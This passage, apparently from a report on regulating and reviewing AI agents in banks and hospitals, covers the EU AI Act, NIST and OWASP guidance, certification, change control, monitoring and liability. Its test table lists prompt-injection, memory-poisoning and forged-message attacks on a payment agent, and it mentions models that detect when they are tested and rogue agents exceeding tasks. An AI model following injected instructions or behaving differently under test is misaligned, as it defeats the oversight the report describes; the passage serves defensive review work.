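A bank also becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it buys a general office agent and uses it to assess borrowers. The 2026 amendments specify that the original supplier must then give the bank technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Without that help, the bank may be unable to demonstrate compliance, so it should read the supplier's terms before it builds anything.

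For medical devices, the outside assessor is a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority designates to assess products. EU device law requires one for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The lowest class of device doesn't need one, so it isn't high-risk by the first route. An emergency triage agent may fall under both device law and Annex III. If it does, the amendments require the provider to follow the device procedure. The rules on dates don't cover this overlap, so the provider should plan for the earlier date.

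Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* explains that notified bodies will check a device against both laws in a single procedure. Team-NB, which represents these bodies, warns that they may need a new designation under the AI Act to do this. The amendments let existing notified bodies for devices assess AI for now if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. They must apply for the new designation by January 28, 2028.

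Each notified body's designation will use codes to list the types of AI it may assess, and one code expressly includes agentic AI. A company that makes a prescribing agent should check that its notified body has the right codes, because a body with long experience of image-recognition software may know little about credentials and tool calls.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, a Commission proposal would also change the device route by exempting medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless a later act applied specific ones to them. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the device-law revision in December. Until the revision becomes law, the AI Act's requirements remain in place.

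### What the Act demands of a high-risk agent

Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 matter most for control software. The last column below gives one way to apply each to a mortgage agent.

| Article | What it demands | For a mortgage agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and test against measures set in advance | List the ways a forged payslip could change a decision, and set the acceptable error rate before testing |
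| 12, record-keeping | Log events automatically throughout the system's life | Log each tool call, the data it returned and the resulting recommendation |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Give loan officers the factors behind each recommendation, and a tested stop control |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist attempts to alter the system's behaviour | Test the agent with prompt injections, and limit what it can do if one succeeds |

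Article 9 describes a continuing process, so a risk assessment from launch day becomes inadequate once the agent gets a new tool.

Article 12 does not require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months, but a lender will often need to keep more detailed logs for longer. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. A lender would struggle to give that explanation if its logs didn't connect tool calls to cases.

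Article 14 requires more oversight where the system has more autonomy or poses more risk. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a lender could comply with an officer who reads each file or with one who monitors hundreds of cases and can intervene.

Article 15 lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. It does not name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a payslip fits the second description well. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products. A product that falls under that law and meets its security requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration under that law covers them. This does not extend to Article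 15's accuracy requirements.

None of the four articles requires a machine-readable policy profile, an enforcement point outside the model, or independent testing. A provider could decide that it needs all three to comply, and for an agent that can act on loan applications it probably should. But that is an engineering judgement, and another provider could decide differently. Technical standards are meant to narrow these differences, but many are late. ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace them, because a certificate under it gives no legal presumption that a system meets the Act.

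### The dates now in force

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, days before those rules would have started to apply.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties begin to apply |
| December 2, 2026 | Generative systems already on the market before August 2 must mark their output as AI-generated |
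| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's requirements |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III uses, such as credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules apply to Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems for public authorities must comply |

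White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* stresses that the postponement covers only part of the Act. For example, a bank's customer-service agent must already tell customers they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Older systems get a further exemption. If a bank puts a mortgage agent into service in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until its design changes significantly. The amendments don't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change. A cautious bank would assume it does, since a new model can change the agent's behavior in every case. On that reading, few agents are likely to keep the exemption for long if their vendors replace the models every few months. The exemption also gives banks a reason to launch early and then put off improvements, which is the opposite of what a security reviewer would want.

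### NIST's work on agents

NIST's publications are voluntary for private companies, but US contracts and supervisors often refer to them. The AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February 2026 under CAISI, the NIST centre that also tests models. It supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative is a programme of work, not a standard, so a reviewer cannot check a vendor's claim to comply with it.

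NIST's control overlays will be more useful to reviewers. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In October 2026, it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order had required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

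NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, puts the agent volume last in a series of five and aims to finish them all in 2027. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two by mid-2026. But when it updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, in October, the January outline on predictive AI was still the only overlay text there. For now, a bank that wants to use SP 800-53 for an agent has to choose the controls itself. Even after the overlays are finished, NIST will let organisations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

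NIST has also started a series on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. In an August blog post, *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with another post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. These posts may indicate what a later standard will contain, but a reviewer can't record a failure to follow them as a breach of a NIST standard.

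Late in 2026, NIST published guidance on rogue agents. Like NIST's other guidance, it is not legally binding on private companies. The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that the guidance leaves the victims of such agents dangerously exposed. This is a reasonable concern for any incident plan, because a bank whose agent gets into another company's systems needs to warn that company as well as stop the agent.

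| NIST's work | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | A continuing programme |
| Agent overlay | Planned for 2027 | No draft on the project's page in October 2026 |
| Agent identity series | August and October 2026 | Blog posts |
| Guidance on rogue agents | Late 2026 | Published, voluntary |
| Guidelines on protecting access tokens | September 2026 | Final, but not specific to agents |

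Agents rely heavily on access tokens, which are digital passes that let software into another system without a password. NIST (2026) announced its token guidelines on September 15, and a reviewer can already use them to check whether an attacker could steal the payment-repair agent's tokens and act in its place.

### What OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance offer a reviewer

OWASP is a nonprofit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In December 2025, it released a list of the top ten risks for applications that use agents. A reviewer can turn each item into a test, as these examples for the payment-repair agent show.

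| OWASP risk | A test for the payment-repair agent |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Put an instruction in the payment message's free-text field |
| Tool misuse | Ask the agent to use its file-writing tool on a different file |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Try its credentials on the payment-release system |
| Supply chain | Replace one of its tools with an altered copy |
| Unexpected code execution | Send a file that contains a script |
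| Memory and context poisoning | Plant a false account number in an earlier case |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forge a message from another agent |
| Cascading failures | Feed it one wrong directory entry and count the affected payments |
| Exploiting human trust | Give the clerk a confident explanation for a wrong number |
| Rogue agents | Check whether staff can find and stop an agent that exceeds its task |

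The list is a good reminder of which types of attack to test. It has no sector rules and no pass mark, so "tested against the OWASP top ten" could describe ten quick attempts or ten weeks of work. It also mainly covers security failures. For example, the outdated policy and the untraceable logs in Guda and colleagues' deployment don't fit any of the ten items well.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and links them to other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. It also divides responsibilities among the model's developer, the cloud provider, the application's developer and the customer, which is probably its most useful feature for a reviewer. If a hospital assumes that its vendor revokes old credentials and the vendor assumes that the hospital does, working through the matrix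 together should reveal that neither does.

Vendors can answer a questionnaire based on the matrix and publish their answers in the Alliance's registry. The first level of the registry is self-assessment, and a higher level adds outside certification. A hospital should check which level a vendor has reached, because a long self-assessment can look more impressive than it is. Even at the higher level, the evidence covers the vendor's organisation and services, so the hospital still has to test its own configuration.

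### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

Certification has two parts. An accredited auditor examines the vendor's policies and controls, and outside testers use adversarial scenarios to try to make the agent produce harmful or invented answers, leak data or call tools it shouldn't use. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, which also audits against older security standards. The certificate lasts a year, and the vendor must have the technical tests repeated at least every three months.

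An AIUC-1 certificate is much stronger evidence about an agent than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because testers have run the agent and tried to make it fail. The quarterly tests also suit products that change often. But like a Common Criteria certificate, it covers a vendor's product. For example, a certified agent might pass every test of its tool calls in the vendor's test environment. If a bank then connects the agent to its supplier directory through an account with too many permissions, the certificate remains valid even though nobody has tested the agent with that account.

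The vendor pays for its own certification, as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. A company that arranges insurance has some reason to want accurate tests, because insurers will not keep covering agents that cause large losses. It also has a reason to want many certified customers. Claims data would eventually show which incentive is stronger, but the market is too young to have produced much.

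A bank can use the certificate well by asking for the full test report and comparing the tested tools, permissions and model version with the ones it uses. It can then focus its own tests on the differences.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the first governance framework in the world designed specifically for agents. It has four parts:

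- **Assess and limit the risks in advance.** Choose suitable tasks, and restrict the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
- **Make people meaningfully accountable.** Decide which actions need a person's approval, and guard against approvals given out of habit.
- **Use technical controls throughout the agent's life.** Test before launch, limit the agent to approved services, and monitor it afterwards.
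- **Help users act responsibly.** Tell them what the agent can do, and train those who work with it.

The first three parts correspond closely to decisions in a policy profile. A bank would use the first to bar the payment-repair agent from releasing any money, the second to require a clerk's approval, and the third to restrict which systems the agent can reach. The framework does not supply the rules or a format for them.

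Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to agents that an organisation buys as well as those it builds, so a hospital can't treat a bought agent's mistakes as only the vendor's problem. Nobody certifies compliance, so a company's claim to follow the framework is a self-assessment.

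### US government tests of frontier models

The United States has also begun to test the most capable AI models before release. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before wider release. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) reports that the administration had finished its plans by August 3, but had not published the metrics or said which results it would disclose.

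The government's tests measure how much a model could help someone attack computer systems. They are not designed to show whether an agent would follow an instruction hidden in a payment message, or whether a bank's enforcement point would stop it. The testers don't have the bank's tools, credentials or policy profile. PYMNTS suggests that banks may come to treat the tests as a seal of inspection, which would be a mistake because a model that is of little use to hackers could still be easy to deceive.

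The order says the process is not a licence, but the government has other ways to restrict a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. A bank whose agent depended on one of them would have needed a replacement for 19 days. Switching models is an invalidation trigger, so the bank should test a second model before it needs one.

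## Whether approval before deployment is enough

EU law lets a bank approve its own mortgage agent, and US guidance leaves the controls on an agent to the bank that runs it. So in many cases the organisation decides whether to require an independent review and a policy profile before launch. Both take time and money, and they describe an agent that may change a month later.

### Why require both before launch

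Monitoring usually finds an error after it has happened, which is too late if the agent has already paid a fraudster or a patient has taken the wrong dose. The people affected can't protect themselves either. A loan applicant, for example, cannot see which accounts the agent uses or which rules it follows, and may not know that an agent is involved. Somebody else has to check the agent on the applicant's behalf.

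A third argument is that defects cost less to fix before launch. This is weaker than it sounds as a general claim about software. Tim Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently take more effort. But they measured developers' work, and much of the cost of a defect in an agent is outside the code, because staff have to recover payments, reissue letters and reconstruct old decisions.

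A simple comparison shows when a review before launch is worth its price. Let $p$ be the chance of a serious defect, $d$ the chance that the review finds it, and $L$ the harm it would otherwise do before anyone stopped it. On the other side are the review's cost $K$, the agent's daily benefit $B$, and the delay in days, $t$. The review pays for itself if

$$p\,d\,L > K + B\,t$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can release payments, with $p$ = 5%, $d$ = 60% and $L$ = €5 million. The review prevents an expected loss of €150,000. If it costs €60,000 and delays a benefit of €1,000 a day by 30 days, the total cost is €90,000, so it is worth doing. For the payment-repair agent, which cannot release money, $L$ might be €200,000. The same review would then cost 15 times the €6,000 expected loss it prevents.

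The second result depends on the agent having no way to release money. Checking an agent's accounts and routes takes much less work than a full review, so it makes sense to check every agent this way and use the findings to decide which ones need the full review.

The argument for writing the policy profile first is that, until it exists, the enforcement point can only block everything or let actions through unchecked.

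### How a change affects an approval

The most common objection is that approval becomes outdated. American Banker's article on regulatory silence argues that fully validating AI tools before deployment is nearly impossible, because vendors keep updating them and people keep finding new uses for them. This argument is strong for models but weaker for control software, because a gateway that refuses altered requests will refuse them whichever model sends them. A change therefore needs to invalidate only the findings that depend on what changed.

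Hsu and colleagues want every profile to distinguish changes that void it, changes that require a partial retest, and changes that don't matter. A riskier class of action, the loss of a critical control or a new owner would normally void it. So would a change to the model that could alter tested behaviour. Their draft leaves open exactly which changes need a full evaluation. For the payment-repair agent, three changes might work like this:

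| Change | Findings that lapse | What to retest | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new model version | How often the agent proposes something wrong, and how often clerks notice | The whole deployment, including prompt injections and planted errors | The agent has no account that can release money |
| The bank adds a tool that checks an account holder's name with other banks | The list of routes, and any claim that no data leaves the bank | The tool's credentials, what it sends out and the text it returns | The gateway's refusal of altered requests |
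| The bank requires two clerks for corrections above €10,000 | Decisions on those corrections, and approvals still waiting under the old rule | A fixed set of cases, listing every decision that changed | Tests of the model and the routes |

Clerks matter in the first case because a new model could make fewer mistakes but explain them more persuasively, so that clerks miss more of them. If the vendor still offers the old version, the bank can keep using it while testing the new one, so a contract that guarantees a few months of overlap is valuable.

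The new tool in the second case creates a route for leaks, because each query sends an account number out of the bank. It also creates a route for prompt injections, because each reply contains a name that a stranger chose. It carries these risks even though it only looks things up and so seems to belong to the safest class of action.

A stricter policy, as in the third case, can usually take effect at once. Loosening a policy needs more care, but delay causes problems here too, as the outdated identity check in Guda and colleagues' deployment showed.

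Invalidation triggers work only if the change is detected. An expiry date also covers undetected changes, such as a vendor quietly altering a hosted service. If an approval lasts 30 days and the renewal test detects the change, the altered agent runs for 30 days at most.

Hsu and colleagues also suggest that approvals lapse by default after a set number of days unless someone reasserts or revalidates them. An owner can reassert a claim with one click, without looking at the agent, so high-risk agents should be revalidated with a new test. A bank that retested 200 agents every month would need 2,400 tests a year, which is practical only if software runs most of them.

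### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device regulators have faced the same problem for longer. The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that retrained its software could therefore need a new submission each time.

The FDA's solution is to let the manufacturer submit its planned changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan:

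- **Description of modifications.** What the manufacturer intends to change, in enough detail to test.
- **Modification protocol.** How it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

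The guidance's hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is. In one, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, and it can release the update if it meets the targets in the plan. If the retrained software also turns out to predict a crisis before it starts, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan didn't include a way to test predictions. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows retraining for a certain group of patients, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so the update needs a new submission.

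A bank could agree on a similar plan with its reviewer. For a new model version from the same vendor, the plan might require 300 new runs without a forbidden proposal, a drop of no more than two points in completed repairs, and a tested way to return to the old version. If the update failed to meet any of these requirements, or the bank wanted to change the tests, the reviewer would have to look again.

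This applies the idea more loosely than the FDA intends. Unlike a device maker, which knows what it changed, a bank usually knows only that its vendor has a new model. The FDA advises manufacturers to include in their plans a limited number of specific changes that they can verify. Such plans therefore suit new tool versions or approval limits better than new models. For new models, the bank has to rely on tests of behaviour and on controls that the model cannot affect.

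One real example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease from scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to the software that had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the developers compared results for patient subgroups with those of the previous version.

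Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. The researchers concluded that there must be barriers nobody has identified yet. Uptake may be low partly because the plans are voluntary and hard to revise, since the FDA generally requires a new submission to change one. With so few plans in use, there is little evidence on how safe the updates made under them are.

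The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### What monitoring can catch

Critics of prior approval often propose monitoring the agent in use instead. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, supports part of this argument. It notes that tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and that some models have detected when they were being tested.

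The report also explains why monitoring is hard. It draws on three workshops in 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on 87 papers. It therefore shows which problems practitioners raise, not how often monitoring fails. Several of them would affect the payment-repair agent:

- **Missing answers.** To measure errors, the bank needs to know the right account number. It may learn that a correction was wrong only when a supplier complains weeks later.
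- **Scattered logs.** The model's vendor, the gateway and the payment system may each hold part of the record.
- **No agreed response.** Participants said it was often unclear what to do once a monitor had found something odd.
- **Cost and incentives.** Some organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and few have much reason to report their own incidents.
- **Speed.** People may not keep up with a system that works faster than they can read.

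Even good monitoring can be slow to detect a rise in errors. Suppose the share of corrections that are wrong but get past the clerks doubles from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank needs to check about 900 corrections. At 20 careful checks a day, that takes 45 working days. If the agent makes 500 corrections a day, about 225 additional errors will have got through by then. If approval expired monthly, the agent would have to be retested sooner.

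Hospitals face a similar gap. *AEGIS* explains that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in a device's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

A faster signal is the number of calls that the policy engine refuses. The bank can count these every day without checking whether the agent's answers were right, and a jump after a model update is a good reason to suspend the agent. To avoid an argument then, the bank should set the threshold for suspension before launch and name the person who will act on it.

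Monitoring is a good way to find out that an approval no longer holds. It can replace the approval only where someone can reverse the agent's errors or where the bank can tolerate the errors that happen before anyone notices.

### What reviews cost small organisations

A review costs roughly the same whether an agent handles ten payments a day or ten thousand. In the comparison above, $K$ stays fixed while $L$ and $B$ are smaller for smaller organisations. A rule that makes sense for a large bank could therefore keep a credit union or a rural clinic from using agents at all, even if its members or patients would gain the most from faster service.

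Published prices come mainly from neighbouring fields. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged \$24,335 to review a standard device submission, or \$6,084 for a small business, and the manufacturer's own testing cost extra. Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate for basic security controls, costs the smallest organisations a few hundred pounds. Hsu and colleagues give no price for their scheme. They plan to measure the effort in pilots, and allow for stopping if even self-declared profiles prove expensive and of little use.

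Hsu and colleagues propose cutting costs by reviewing a shared platform once instead of each agent built on it. Software must enforce the platform's limits on what agents can do, and a single case of an agent exceeding those limits voids the approval of every agent on the platform.

If 200 small banks shared such a platform, separate reviews at €60,000 each would cost €12 million in total. A single, much more thorough review for €1 million would cost each bank €5,000.

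Banks that share a platform can all fail at once. Suppose every review leaves a 2% chance that a serious defect remains. If 200 banks use separate systems, about four would have a defect. If they share one platform, the expected number is still four, but this reflects a 2% chance that all 200 have the same defect. The better-funded review should lower that chance, but a failure would still affect every bank, so customers couldn't switch to one that was working.

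In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in banks and hospitals. The update was a data file rather than a new version of the program, so customers who had chosen to delay new versions received it anyway. Operators of a shared platform therefore need to release every kind of change in stages, including changes that seem minor.

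A shared review also can't cover what each customer adds. According to Hsu and colleagues, the platform's claim covers only containment, not whether an agent does its work well. A clinic would still have to check its own accounts, policy profile and connections to its records.

### What a certificate says about its holder

A certificate can mislead buyers if it attracts untrustworthy applicants. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (Edelman, 2006) examined more than 500,000 popular websites, some of which carried a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. According to data from SiteAdvisor, a service that flags sites for malicious content or spam, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

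In terms of odds, the difference is

$$\frac{0.054/0.946}{0.025/0.975} \approx 2.2$$

Since few sites had the seal, this means an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to hold it as a trustworthy one. An extra check that passed every trustworthy site would have had to reject about 55% of the untrustworthy sites with the seal just to make certified sites as trustworthy, on average, as uncertified ones.

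Edelman attributes the pattern to adverse selection. A dubious site has more reason to apply for a seal than a famous one because it gains more from it, and TRUSTe's checks were too lax to keep dubious sites out. The study does not show that the seal made sites worse. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman also reported the pattern among complex commercial sites alone. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

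Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. This does not answer the objection, because it does not show whether the sites TRUSTe rejected were the untrustworthy ones. Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006) reports TRUSTe's more relevant reply that many of the worst offenders had already left its list. TRUSTe's standards also concerned consent to the use of personal data, while SiteAdvisor looked for adware and spam. The seal may therefore have been a better guide to privacy policies than to safety, though many visitors probably did not make that distinction.

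Evidence from the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme supports the opposite view. The scheme covers five technical controls, including security updates and access rights. At the basic level, an assessor checks the organisation's answers to a questionnaire, and a higher level adds hands-on tests. The UK government reports that organisations with these controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance.

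That figure compares organisations that chose to adopt the controls with others that did not, and the first group probably includes more firms that were already careful. Their existing caution alone is unlikely to make them 12.5 times less likely to claim, so the controls probably explain part of the difference, though how much is unknown. Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because many small UK organisations get free insurance with certification, and a firm that never chose a policy may forget to claim on it.

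Cyber Essentials covers the controls that stop common attacks, and the insurance figures measure losses from attacks. TRUSTe, by contrast, mainly checked something other than what Edelman measured. A buyer of a certified agent should therefore ask whether the assessors tested for the failure the buyer is worried about.

Adverse selection is also a reason to make review compulsory for high-risk agents, because a vendor with a doubtful product then can't stand out by volunteering for it. But making review compulsory doesn't make reviewers strict, as Gujarat's factory audits showed.

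### Trials and gradual authority

An organisation can also start with a small supervised trial, in which a regulator lets it use its system with real customers under agreed limits, as Utah did with its prescription agent. In the UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing programme, firms try out AI in real markets and discuss the results with the regulator's staff. Trials produce evidence from real use, which laboratory tests cannot. But firms volunteer for them and may take more care while someone is watching, and the first customers bear the risk.

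An organisation can apply the same idea without a regulator. The payment-repair agent might begin by drafting corrections for clerks to enter. Later it could write them after approval, and later still make small ones alone if the number matches the supplier directory. At each stage, the most the bank can lose before it notices an error is roughly

$$\text{cap per repair} \times \text{repairs per day} \times \text{days until someone notices}$$

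If each automatic repair is capped at €500, there are 40 repairs a day, and the bank takes five days to notice an error, the errors can total at most €100,000. A cap of €5,000 raises that limit to €1 million. The bank can therefore keep the cap low while it measures how quickly it notices errors, then decide how far to raise it.

Collecting enough evidence before the model changes is difficult. To show that fewer than one correction in 1,000 is wrong, the bank needs about 3,000 checked corrections without an error. At 20 a day, this takes 150 working days, or about seven months, and a new model version restarts the count. If the vendor replaces its model every six months, the agent will never qualify. The bank then has to either accept weaker evidence or base the wider authority on a control that doesn't depend on the model, such as the directory match.

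Ordinary work also includes few attacks. A fraudster who finds a weakness while the cap is €500 has good reason to wait until the cap is €5,000, so the bank should repeat its attack tests before each increase.

Gradual authority still requires a review before launch, because the cap depends on the control software that enforces it. If the agent can bypass the enforcement point, the bank's loss has no limit at any stage. Gradual authority can let the bank postpone gathering most of the evidence about the model.

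### Liability and insurance

Another alternative is to skip approval and make the operator pay for any harm the agent causes. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works better than safety rules. It has the advantage when the operator understands the risk better than a regulator does, and it costs little to administer when harm is rare. It works badly when the operator can't afford to pay or when victims are unlikely to sue.

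Banks and hospitals generally know their own agents best, and large ones can pay damages. But liability also depends on victims suing. An applicant who is given the wrong reasons for a refusal may never find out, and an error that costs 10,000 customers €50 each may not be worth a lawsuit to any of them. Liability is a better substitute for approval where the loss is large and visible, such as a misdirected payment, than where it is small or hidden.

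Vendor contracts can also put the loss from an agent's error on the party least able to prevent it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees, while courts hold the organisation that uses the agent responsible. Under such a cap, a bank that pays €50,000 a year for an agent that misdirects €2 million could recover at most €50,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor's model caused the error.

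Insurance could fill the gap and reward good controls with lower premiums. An insurer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to inspect the agent carefully. But according to the same article, new standard clauses have let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 1, 2026. The article also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but without the number of cases, this figure is little help in estimating the risk of any one agent.

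Insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and agents whose models change every few months produce little data that stays relevant. For now, a bank should check whether its policy covers the agent. An insurer that does offer cover may ask for an independent review first, which would reintroduce prior approval as a condition of the contract.

### Regulators that prefer principles

Some regulators avoid fixed conditions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority relies on duties about results that apply whatever technology a firm uses, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. US bank regulators left agents out of their 2026 guidance on models. The FDA has relaxed its approach to some decision-support tools and plans new ways to evaluate performance in real use, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

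The best argument for this approach is that refusing to use AI also carries risk. American Banker's article on regulatory silence gives the example of a bank that can't deploy AI to defend its systems because it validates every tool as if it were a model of future loan losses. Attackers don't wait for validation, so the bank's caution makes it less safe. A fixed condition can also encourage people to do only what its wording requires.

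The other American Banker article accepts that the old guidance didn't fit agents but criticizes regulators for removing it without replacing it. It says examiners will probably still ask banks how they test and challenge their agents. If so, each bank has to guess what a good answer is, and small banks have fewer people to work it out.

Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants repeatedly asked for standards and practical guidance on monitoring, but they also cite a paper warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A regulator could meet both concerns by specifying what organisations must prove and letting them choose how. For example, it could require any organisation whose agent can take irreversible actions to show that nothing bypasses its enforcement point. The rule would still apply when a new model or a new kind of tool arrived, and an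 examiner could still tell whether a bank had complied.
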